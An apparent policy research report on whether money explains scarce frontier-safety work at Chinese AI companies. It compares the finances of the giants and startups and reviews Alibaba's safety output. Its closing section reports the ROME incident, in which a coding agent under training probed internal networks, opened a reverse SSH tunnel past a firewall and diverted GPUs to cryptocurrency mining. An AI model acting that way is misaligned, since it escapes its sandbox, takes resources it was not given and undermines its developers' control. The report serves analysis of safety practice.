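# Does money buy safety research? Frontier-safety work at rich and poor Chinese AI companies

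## Money as an explanation for scarce safety work, and how to test it inside China

Large internet groups and young startups share the lead in Chinese AI development. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, makes the Hunyuan models. Baidu, whose main business is web search, makes the Ernie models. These four companies pay for AI out of other profitable businesses. The three startups, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, depend on investors and revenue from their AI. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models and companion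 apps.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, fits neither group. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. We could therefore learn little from its conduct about how ordinary wealth or poverty affects a company.

Frontier-safety work means research, testing and safeguards aimed at severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a system. Chinese companies publish little of it. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, of 857 models that the seven companies, DeepSeek and a smaller developer called StepFun released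 between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and in nine of those the result was out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The count gives minor variants the same weight as flagships, which makes the picture look worse than it is. But it also includes safety tests of every sort, so the share that deals with severe harms must be smaller.

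Flagship models look little better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an American nonprofit, compares what nine developers disclosed about testing whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all described such tests. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral gave no details, though any of these four may have run tests in private. Outsiders can observe safety output (papers, evaluations, tools, staff and release decisions), and that is what needs explaining.

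### The economic explanation

The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies cannot afford more safety work. The argument for this starts with price competition. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) described Chinese AI companies offering discounts to win market share. Analysts expected the cuts to continue because rival models were becoming more similar in ability and cheaper to run. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported the same week that the price war had continued even as models grew larger. Companies also earn little from text chat and general assistants inside China, according to Graylin and colleagues. Video generation is the exception, and growth comes mostly from customers abroad.

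Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, two journalists who cover AI, toured Chinese labs in May 2026, and practically every researcher they met complained of too little computing power, according to *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026). When chips are scarce, a safety test adds to the rent on the machines and also takes chip time away from training or paying customers.

Serious tests can take many such hours. The Future of Life Institute describes how OpenAI ran its GPT-5.5 model against 15 simulated computer networks and scored the attacks over 16 trials. Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute gave the same model budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Testers also like to have a version without trained refusals, which can hide what a model is able to do, and someone has to make that version. In China the shortage extends to engineers.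 Graylin and colleagues heard that adapting models to domestic chips, which practitioners say are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, takes a lot of engineering time.

A company short of money, chips and engineers has to decide what to drop. It keeps its content filter, because a chatbot cannot legally open to the Chinese public without one. It drops testing for help with biological weapons early, because that testing brings in no customers and satisfies no Chinese regulator. Pressure to catch up adds to the reasons for dropping it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

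The evidence for this last step is much weaker than the evidence for low prices and scarce chips, and comes mainly from what people in the industry say. Several people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would sell China more computing power if it cared about safety. They may be right, but anyone who wanted the export controls lifted would say the same. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own, and a lab with that attitude might do no more safety work if it were rich.

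Costs also vary a great deal between kinds of safety work. Long tests of autonomous hacking need many chips, a paper on the inner workings of a small model needs few, and a safety framework (a published document that sets out which risks a company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how) needs hardly any. A lack of money is therefore a weak explanation for why neither Alibaba nor Zhipu had published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

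### A strong version and a weak one

People who blame money can mean two different things. The strong version holds that money is the main limit, so companies would do frontier-safety work if they could pay for it, and they do more as they get richer. The relevant measure is financial slack, the money a company can spend without endangering its survival or its main products. The giants should have more of it than the startups. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an essay on the startups' struggle for room at the frontier, notes that independent developers lack a mature business's cash flow, deep reserves, and other divisions that could share the cost of AI. Their models and products have to earn back nearly everything they spend on computing. If the strong version is right, the giants should do clearly more frontier-safety work than the startups.

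The weak version is that money is necessary but not sufficient for safety work. A poor company will do little, whatever its leaders want, while a rich one may do much or little for reasons unrelated to money. This version therefore predicts only what poor companies will do, and a rich company that does little is consistent with it. A company that did substantial safety work while it was poor would refute it.

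This makes the weak version easier to defend but less useful. It also depends on how much money is "necessary". If a decent programme takes a few dozen people and a small share of the company's chips, all seven companies may have had enough money for years. The weak version would then be true but would not explain why safety work is scarce.

Defenders of the strong version have some grounds to argue that the giants are not really rich, because AI uses up their cash too. Huxiu puts Tencent and Alibaba's combined capital spending on AI at about 120 billion yuan in a single quarter of 2026, and notes the strain on both companies' free cash flow. But a thousandth of that sum is 120 million yuan a quarter, so a company that spends on this scale and leaves out safety research does so because of its priorities, not because it can't afford the research.

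### Why compare companies within China

Comparing Chinese developers with Western ones would not isolate the effect of money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) puts China's AI buildout at 15–20% of the American level, so Western companies are richer, but they also have better chips and face different laws. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If Anthropic publishes more than Zhipu, the reason could be its money, chips, legal obligations or founders, and counting papers would not show which.

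Inside China, much of this is the same for every company. The seven companies answer to the same national regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules require providers of generative AI to register their algorithms, carry out a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Penalties run up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A national standard provides the method for the assessment. It is formally only a recommendation, but companies treat it as compulsory because regulators judge them by it.

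None of this concerns weapons or loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the main driver of China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration issued in September 2025, names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* records a version 3.0 in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule on frontier risks as of June 2026.

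The state does not do the testing itself either. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, mainly represents China abroad. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found no sign that it evaluates domestic models or imposes requirements on their makers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to evaluate them, but Graylin and colleagues saw little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. This gap in the law helps the comparison. Any frontier-safety work a Chinese company does is largely by choice, so differences between companies reflect what each is able and willing to do.

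Local rules differ a little. Shenzhen, Tencent's home city, requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications but doesn't specify which risks. A draft standard in Shanghai, where MiniMax has its offices, lists deception, self-replication and help with weapons among the abilities to test for. Neither rule is strong enough to explain a large gap in safety work. On newer questions, the authorities deal with giants and startups together. When the Ministry of Commerce considered limits on the export of advanced models in 2026, it consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026).

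All seven also face the same chip controls. The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In 2025 Beijing barred purchases of two chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Domestic chips have not made up for the lost supply, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still rely mainly on Nvidia.

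However, companies under the same export rules can have different supplies of chips. In May 2026 Washington approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Moonshot has allegedly used newer Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Zhipu has trained a version of one model on Huawei hardware. There is also a grey market. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, though this total doesn't show who has them.

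The seven companies also hire from the same few universities and from one another, so a researcher who wants to work on safety could in principle do so at any of them.

### What still differs between the companies

Size is the most awkward difference. A giant with many times the researchers of a startup should publish more papers of every kind even if wealth doesn't affect its priorities, so a raw count means little unless it is adjusted for staff size. The giants also run consumer apps with enormous audiences, which gives them more reason to invest in filters and the protection of minors, while a startup that sells to foreign businesses may face buyers who ask for safety documents. In small companies, a founder's level of interest in safety can determine whether a safety team exists.

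Releasing open weights may also affect how much safety testing a company does. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained model, and the company cannot take it back, so testing before release is more important. But outsiders can also do some of the testing, and the company may be tempted to leave it to them. Both groups release open weights, though Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba has kept certain models closed for business reasons.

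Size and chip supply both favour the giants, so if they do more safety work, money is only one of several possible reasons. If they do not, the finding weakens the economic explanation more than it first appears, because the giants had the money, the people and in some cases the better chips.

### What counts as frontier-safety work

The comparison also depends on what counts as safety work. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A company can therefore truthfully report a large *anquan* team that works only on spam, fraud and forbidden political topics.

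Alignment research tries to make a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. One example is work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can check a model's work when it is too long or difficult to judge directly.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help with harms such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act autonomously in harmful ways. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how much the model could help with known weapons.

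Product safety keeps a deployed service within law and policy. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers one such policy, a 2026 ban. Adding an age check to a companion app in response to the ban is product safety. This work is useful, but it isn't frontier-safety work, and the law or the market would usually require it anyway.

A jailbreak classifier can be either frontier-safety work or product safety. It is a separate model that reads what users type and what the chatbot answers, and blocks attempts to talk the chatbot out of its rules. Anthropic built its "constitutional classifiers" with weapons in mind, and the Future of Life Institute lists them among constructive attempts at existential safety. The same kind of model, trained to catch pornography or political jokes, is a content filter. A sensible rule is to sort classifiers by the harm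 that developers built and tested them against. A classifier counts as frontier-safety work if its paper reports results on weapons or serious cyberattacks, and as product safety if the paper reports only a general score for "harmful" requests.

Some evaluations are also hard to classify. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark as evidence about risk. Zhipu presented its score as a measure of ability, and the Future of Life Institute judged it unrelated to risk assessment. That judgment seems right. A benchmark score becomes a dangerous-capability evaluation when the company uses it to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, or what safeguards it needs.

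A loose definition of safety research would bias the result. The giants have larger consumer services and so, very likely, larger product-safety teams. Anyone who counts every paper on filters and jailbreaks will therefore find, almost by definition, that money buys safety research.

### Which findings would count for or against

The two versions agree on some findings and part ways on others.

| Finding | Strong version | Weak version |
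|---|---|---|
| The giants do clearly more, even relative to their size | Supports it | Fits |
| The giants do no more than the startups | Counts against it | Leaves it standing |
| A startup did substantial work while short of money | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| The startups do more after raising large sums in 2026 | Supports it | Fits |
| The startups do no more, after a fair delay | Counts against it | Leaves it standing |
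| Rich and poor alike skip work that costs almost nothing | Counts against it | Counts against it, for that kind of work |

"Clearly more" should mean more of several kinds of output at once. A handful of papers from one giant is not enough evidence about all four, and a single team's high output may be due more to its leader than to the parent company's profits. The delay in the fifth row depends on the kind of work. A company can run existing tests on its next model within months of raising money, but a research group has to hire people before it can publish.

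Seven companies are also too few for a statistical test to show much. If money made no difference and every ranking of the seven by safety output were equally likely, the four giants would still take the top four places about 3% of the time, because there are 35 ways to choose which three places the startups occupy. If the weakest giant fell just behind the strongest startup, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the giants would be nearly 6%, above the conventional 5% threshold. Ties at zero, which are likely where most companies publish almost nothing, would make the ranking even less informative. The comparison therefore has to rely mostly on the details of what each company did and when it had the money to do it.

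## How much money each company has had, from 2024 to 2026

ByteDance took in more revenue on an average day in the first half of 2026 than Zhipu and MiniMax together did in the whole six months. But revenue is a poor guide to how much money a company can spare, because a company with large sales may already have committed the money elsewhere, while one with small sales and a large bank balance can pay a safety team for years. Cash, losses and spending plans matter too, and some of the seven companies disclose much more about them than others. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish full accounts, as Zhipu and MiniMax have done since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance and Moonshot are private, so most of what outsiders know about their money comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

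The amounts below are in billions of US dollars and cover the first half of 2026 unless a cell gives another date. Losses for Zhipu and MiniMax are adjusted losses, which exclude items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of investors' special shares.

| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Cash | Research spending | Capital spending, all purposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
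| ByteDance | about 120 | about +20 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed; plan for 2026 raised by at least 25% | Press reports |
| Alibaba | 75.3 | +5.3 | about 82 (March 2025) | about 8 (year to March 2025) | about 12 (year to March 2025) | Columnist's dollar figures for revenue and profit; otherwise company accounts |
| Tencent | 59.0 | +16.8 | about 11 after debt (end of 2024) | about 10 (2024) | about 11 (2024) | As for Alibaba |
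| Baidu | about 18 (2024) | about +3.3 (2024) | about 19 (end of 2024) | about 3 (2024) | about 1 (2024) | Company accounts |
| Zhipu | 0.14 | −0.29 | 0.39 (end of 2025, before listing) | 0.32 | 0.01 (2025) | Company accounts |
| MiniMax | 0.12 | −0.29 | 1.32 (June 2026) | 0.30 | about 0.08 | Company accounts; capital spending estimated from the balance sheet |
| Moonshot | not disclosed | not disclosed | over 1.4 (end of 2025); raised at least 5.5 since | not disclosed | not disclosed | Founder's letter to staff; press reports |

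The 2026 figures for Alibaba and Tencent come from Huxiu's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a column that compares them with ByteDance. The older entries for the giants come from their annual results and are far below current capital spending. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $23 billion in one year, including on warehouses and data centres. Huxiu estimates that they invested the equivalent of about $18 billion in AI in a single quarter of 2026.

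Capital spending is a poor measure of what the startups spend on computing, because they rent most of their computing power. Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025 while its research spending rose by 45%, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered name at the time. The company had mostly switched from leasing machines, which counts as capital spending, to buying computing as a service, which counts as a running cost.

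### ByteDance's reported profits

Nearly everything in ByteDance's row comes from one article. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cites three people with knowledge of the results, who said revenue grew by about 30% and profit fell by a single-digit percentage. Chinese outlets repeated the story, but because they all rely on The Information, their agreement does not independently confirm it. One of these reports, Dong's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, adds that ByteDance had about $200 billion in revenue and $42 billion in net profit in 2025.

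If the numbers are right, ByteDance's profit fell because it decided to spend more on AI. Its net margin, the share of revenue left over as profit, was 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to iFeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The company also borrowed about $30 billion from banks, its largest loan. Feng reported that a growing share of its budget would go to Chinese chips (*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026).

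The business outlet Yicai reported in an April 2026 headline that ByteDance's 2025 profit fell by more than 70%, which conflicts with the rise to $42 billion given above. The headline appears among the related articles beside Lü (2026), *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*. The two figures may use different definitions of profit. Even a 70% fall from the 2024 level implied by The Information's figures would have left about $10 billion, roughly eight times what Zhipu and MiniMax together now spend on research in a year.

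### Where the startups' revenue came from

In 2025 Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue, or 534 million of 724 million yuan, from installing and running models on customers' own infrastructure. That share was down from 84.5% in 2024. These customers often want to keep their data on their own machines. The rest of the revenue came from online access, which developers mostly pay for by usage.

Those proportions have since reversed. In the first half of 2026, online access brought in 86.5% of revenue and on-premises work 13.5%, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Most of the new demand came from programmers who use the GLM models to write code.

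MiniMax, by contrast, started with consumers. Apps such as its video generator Hailuo AI produced 69.7% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 36.6% in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that businesses accounted for about 80% of current revenue by August 2026, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Customers outside mainland China paid 60.8% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026.

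Both companies were growing very fast by the summer. Zhipu's August revenue multiplied by twelve came to $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), and MiniMax gave a comparable figure of more than $800 million. Both figures project a full year from one very good month. Zhipu would probably lose money even at August's pace. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts the gross margin on online access at 24.6%, so $1.6 billion of revenue would leave about $390 million for research that costs over $630 million a year.

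By March 2026, Zhipu had also raised its prices for developers to 83% above their level at the end of 2025, and it still could not meet demand. Startups had faced price cuts earlier, but in 2026 Zhipu was limited more by computing power than by low prices.

### Runway before and after the listings

Runway is how long a company's cash will last if it keeps losing money at the same rate. It equals cash divided by yearly cash loss.

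MiniMax listed on 9 January 2026, so its year-end accounts show its position just before the money came in. It held $1,050 million at the end of 2025. Its adjusted loss in the first half of that year was $138.7 million, or about $277 million at a yearly rate:

$1,050 million ÷ $277 million a year ≈ 3.8 years

By the end of June 2026 cash had risen to $1,323 million. But the adjusted loss had more than doubled, to $293 million for the half-year, or $586 million at a yearly rate:

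$1,323 million ÷ $586 million a year ≈ 2.3 years

MiniMax had a shorter runway six months after listing than just before. It had more money but was spending it faster, above all on training models, and its research spending rose from $124 million to $297 million. Its position improved only in mid-July, when it raised more money. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (Bu) puts the amount at HK$15.9 billion after costs, or about $2.0 billion. Adding that to the June balance gives a runway of 5.7 years.

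The adjusted loss only approximates the cash loss, and in 2026 it understated how much cash MiniMax was using. Judging by the change in net assets, the listing brought in roughly $690 million. New bank loans added $98 million, but the cash balance grew by only $272 million, so about $520 million must have gone out in six months. Much of the difference between that and the adjusted loss seems to be spending on equipment and advance payments, which MiniMax may not need to repeat. If it kept spending at the same pace, the June balance would last about 15 months, and the July money would extend that to a little over three years.

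Zhipu was much shorter of money before it listed on 8 January 2026. At the end of 2025 it had about 2.75 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments. Its adjusted loss for the year was 3.18 billion, so it had enough to cover about ten months of losses at that rate. It had been in a similar position a year earlier, with enough to cover roughly a year of losses, and got through 2025 because investors put in more than 2 billion yuan. The listing then brought in 4.5 billion yuan before costs.

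Zhipu also had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit. But a company that borrows to cover its losses has little money to spare. If the economic explanation applies to any of the companies with published accounts, it should apply to Zhipu in 2024 and 2025.

Even then, a small safety team would have been a minor expense. Zhipu had 1,094 employees at the end of 2025 and spent 1.36 billion yuan on their pay that year, including shares, or about 1.25 million yuan each. Twenty safety researchers at that average would have cost 25 million yuan, or 0.8% of the research budget. A team of the same size at MiniMax, which had 568 employees in June 2026, would cost about $5 million a year at the company's average pay, also 0.8% of research spending. Good researchers probably earn more than the average employee, and these estimates leave out computing power, which could easily cost more than salaries.

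### Listings, funding rounds and share prices

Zhipu raised HK$5.0 billion (roughly $640 million) in its January listing by selling shares at HK$116.2 each. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the price had risen by nearly 820% by mid-June. That figure seems to leave out most of the jump Chang was reporting, since the shares closed that day at HK$1,457, about 1,150% above the listing price. They reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, then fell 60% to HK$1,195 at the end of August, when the company was worth HK$556 billion.

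Zhipu received no money from this increase. After a listing, investors mostly buy shares from one another, and the company gets money only when it sells new ones. A higher share price does let the company raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake. In January Zhipu sold about 43 million shares, around 9% of the company, to raise HK$5.0 billion. At the price on 31 August it could have raised the same amount by selling 4.2 million shares, less than 1%. In September it set out to raise $5 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, according to Dong, nearly eight times what the listing had brought in.

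MiniMax had already done something similar. On 14 July it sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, about a tenth of the enlarged company, for HK$9.5 billion. Two days later it borrowed HK$6.5 billion through a convertible bond, a loan that the lenders may exchange for shares at a fixed price of HK$335. The bond pays no interest, since the lenders hope to gain from the shares, and it falls due in 2027. The shares were at HK$314 on 27 August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue*. If the price stays below HK$335, MiniMax will probably have to repay the loan. Its runway after July was 5.7 years with the bond and 4.3 years without it.

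Moonshot has raised all its money privately so far. In May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned mobile operator China Mobile, as China Money Network (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the company was seeking its third funding round in half a year.

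In July, after the success of its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot closed a $3.5 billion round, having originally sought $1–2 billion. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports a valuation of US$35 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars), while *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put it at $30 billion. The difference affects the size of the investors' stake, but not the amount of cash Moonshot raised. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October a further round had taken the valuation to about $50 billion, and that Moonshot was planning to list in early 2027.

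The May and July rounds alone brought Moonshot at least $5.5 billion, about twice what MiniMax raised in 2026 from its listing and its July sales combined. Moonshot has not published its losses, so outsiders cannot work out how long its money will last. It was not obviously poor before these rounds either. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said it had more than 10 billion yuan in cash in a letter to staff that Chinese media reported at the turn of the year.

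The companies' different cash positions complicate the before-and-after comparison. Zhipu offers the clearest test because it went from ten months of runway to a large sum of new money in January 2026. MiniMax already had several years' worth of cash before it listed, and Moonshot probably had a comfortable reserve. If either of them did little safety work in 2025, a lack of cash was not the reason.

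### Problems with treating the giants as the rich group

Baidu is in the same type of business as the other giants but is much less rich. Its profit in 2024 was about 24 billion yuan, an eighth of Tencent's 194 billion, and its revenue fell slightly that year. It was still wealthy compared with the startups, with a research budget of about 22 billion yuan, ten times Zhipu's that year. If the economic explanation is right, Baidu should do less safety work than Tencent or Alibaba but more than Zhipu.

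A rich parent company may also give its model team little money. The giants do not publish how much they give the teams that train their models, or the safety researchers in those teams. Profits from games or advertising can go to food delivery, shareholders, or data centres that the company rents to cloud customers. A safety researcher at a giant could have to compete as hard for chips as one at a startup.

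Alibaba has the most obvious reason to economise. In the first half of 2026 it made less than a third of Tencent's profit despite larger sales, and by September it was seeking about $10 billion from investors to pay for AI infrastructure. Individual teams may well have tight budgets as a result, though twenty researchers would cost very little compared with these sums.

ByteDance's experience suggests that even the quality of a company's models depends only loosely on its parent's wealth. Huxiu and Dong both judge that ByteDance has fallen behind Moonshot and Alibaba in language models, although Moonshot is tiny by comparison. ByteDance seems to have chosen to accept some of that lag. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting in July that the company would not train its models on the outputs of leading American models, even if this left it behind Chinese rivals for a while.

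Alibaba and Tencent own parts of the startups. China Money Network lists both as investors in Moonshot. Alibaba disclosed paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in its financial year to March 2024, though later rounds will have reduced that share. It also held more than a tenth of MiniMax before the listing, and both giants invested in Zhipu. Some of the money that kept the startups going in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from the giants they are being compared with. The giants are also customers. Zhipu says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all built its GLM-5 model into their services within a day of its release.

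Alibaba holds only a minority stake in Moonshot, so Moonshot's managers cannot draw on Alibaba's cash when they run short. Moonshot's Kimi models also compete directly with Alibaba's Qwen. As a shareholder, Alibaba could press for safety testing, but Moonshot would still have to find the staff and the chips.

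## Safety work at Alibaba

Alibaba published four papers relevant to extreme AI risks from January 2024 through May 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's count. One appeared in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026.

The institute counts work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, whether from people who misuse AI or from models that pursue the wrong goals. This includes studies of a model's inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault. It excludes papers mainly about making models more capable, papers on factual errors, and the model cards that accompany a release.

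The count is probably a little low. It builds on a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept for his project AI Lab Watch, which did not cover Alibaba. The institute's staff added Alibaba's papers from their own search, and they could easily have missed papers in Chinese or papers whose titles don't mention safety. The published report gives totals without titles, so readers can't tell whether the four papers are serious studies of loss of control or modest ones on narrower problems.

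*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team, is an example of Alibaba's alignment research on scalable oversight, though the institute may not have counted it. The team collected 3,400 test cases, mostly step-by-step solutions to competition-level maths problems, and had human experts mark the first wrong step in each faulty solution. A model then had to find that step or recognise that the solution contained no error. Models trained specifically to grade reasoning steps generally did worse than general models asked to criticise the solution. The best open model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o but trailed its o1-mini.

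A developer can use a test like this to learn how far it can trust one model to check another's work, which matters for safety. But the same test helps a company build models that are better at maths, so Alibaba would have had reason to do this research even if it had no interest in safety.

### Two safety teams of unknown size

The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba has a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer in the team that builds the Qwen models and the other in Alibaba's security team. It doesn't say how the teams divide the work, but judging by their names, the split is probably a common one. A model team can change how a model behaves through training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. A security team protects the services and computers around the model. At an e-commerce and cloud group, it also deals with fraud, spam and break-ins, and most of that work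 is unrelated to frontier safety.

The institute gives no headcount for either layer. Its reviewers raised Alibaba's mark for safety frameworks slightly because the company has dedicated safety teams, but the evidence sheets they were given listed no team, mission or staff number for Alibaba under that heading. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people on the Qwen team work on safety, or how many of them work on anything beyond content filters.

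If the teams are small, salaries are unlikely to be the reason. Twenty researchers paid five times Zhipu's average would cost only about 0.2% of Alibaba's research budget.

Alibaba doesn't appear to pay for safety research elsewhere either. The institute found no grants or mentoring programme for outside researchers. Alibaba does help them by releasing its Qwen models openly. The models are among the most widely used in the world, and anyone can study their inner workings without asking permission.

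### Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team's main public safety tool is Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers that it released in September 2025. They label each request or reply as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a middle category for material that one service might block and another allow. One version classifies complete messages, and another checks a reply as the chatbot writes it, so that the service can stop it partway.

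The classifier's categories include violence, sexual material, self-harm, personal information, copyright violations and politically sensitive topics. Violence covers instructions for making weapons, so there is some overlap with severe harm. But the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures performance mainly on general collections of harmful requests, with no particular focus on biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, so Qwen3Guard belongs with product safety.

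Building a guard is also not alignment research, because a guard doesn't change the chatbot behind it. If the chatbot would explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it will still do so whenever the guard is absent or makes a mistake. A guard that looks for forbidden content is also poorly suited to detecting an agent that writes harmless-looking commands for a purpose nobody gave it.

Qwen3Guard comes closest to alignment work when the Qwen team uses it in training. The team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with a reward based partly on Qwen3Guard's classifications and partly on whether the answers were helpful. This changed the model's own behaviour, but teaching a model to avoid answers that the classifier would flag is a much narrower aim than making it pursue what its developers and users intend.

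Open weights limit the protection further, because anyone who downloads one of the open Qwen 3.5 or 3.6 models can run it without Qwen3Guard. The Future of Life Institute found nothing in these models to stop a user from retraining them until they no longer refuse. Alibaba does not release the weights of its strongest models, such as Qwen 3.5 Max, so it can put a filter in front of them and withdraw them if something goes wrong.

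Public test scores suggest that Alibaba has made much more progress on everyday harmful requests than on expert ones. The institute collected results for a newer model, Qwen3.6-max-preview, in May 2026. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, the model scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with results. But it appears to have answered 99.5% of the virology questions in a test run by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Experts think a model should refuse these questions because the answers could help someone do harm.

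That last figure must be the share of questions that Qwen did not refuse. The institute calls it a refusal rate, which would make Qwen almost perfectly cautious, but averages it with other scores on which lower is better. A high figure doesn't prove that a company has ignored the danger, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score and Google does test its models for biological risks. But the figure does mean that we can learn very little about weapons risks from a near-perfect mark for general safety.

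### The ROME incident

In late 2025 an Alibaba team was training ROME, an experimental agent that writes and runs code, when the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. *Let It Flow* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes the training system, which has three parts. ROLL handles the reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. ROCK provides sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where the agent's code is supposed to run without affecting anything else. iFlow CLI manages the information the agent sees as it works. The agent has to run real commands in this system to learn a programmer's job.

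ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model, probed Alibaba's internal networks, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a remote computer. Firewalls normally block unauthorized connections from outside, but a reverse tunnel avoids this because the connection starts from inside. Whoever is at the other end can then send commands back through it.

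ROME also diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining cryptocurrency. Its instructions had not mentioned tunnels or mining. The Cryptonomist (2026), a trade publication, reports that the diversion raised Alibaba's costs and exposed the company to legal and reputational risks.

According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, the researchers discovered this through a burst of Alibaba Cloud firewall alerts about outgoing traffic, not by watching the agent. They at first suspected weak network settings or an outside break-in. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, and the suspicious traffic kept coinciding with particular training episodes, which pointed to the agent itself.

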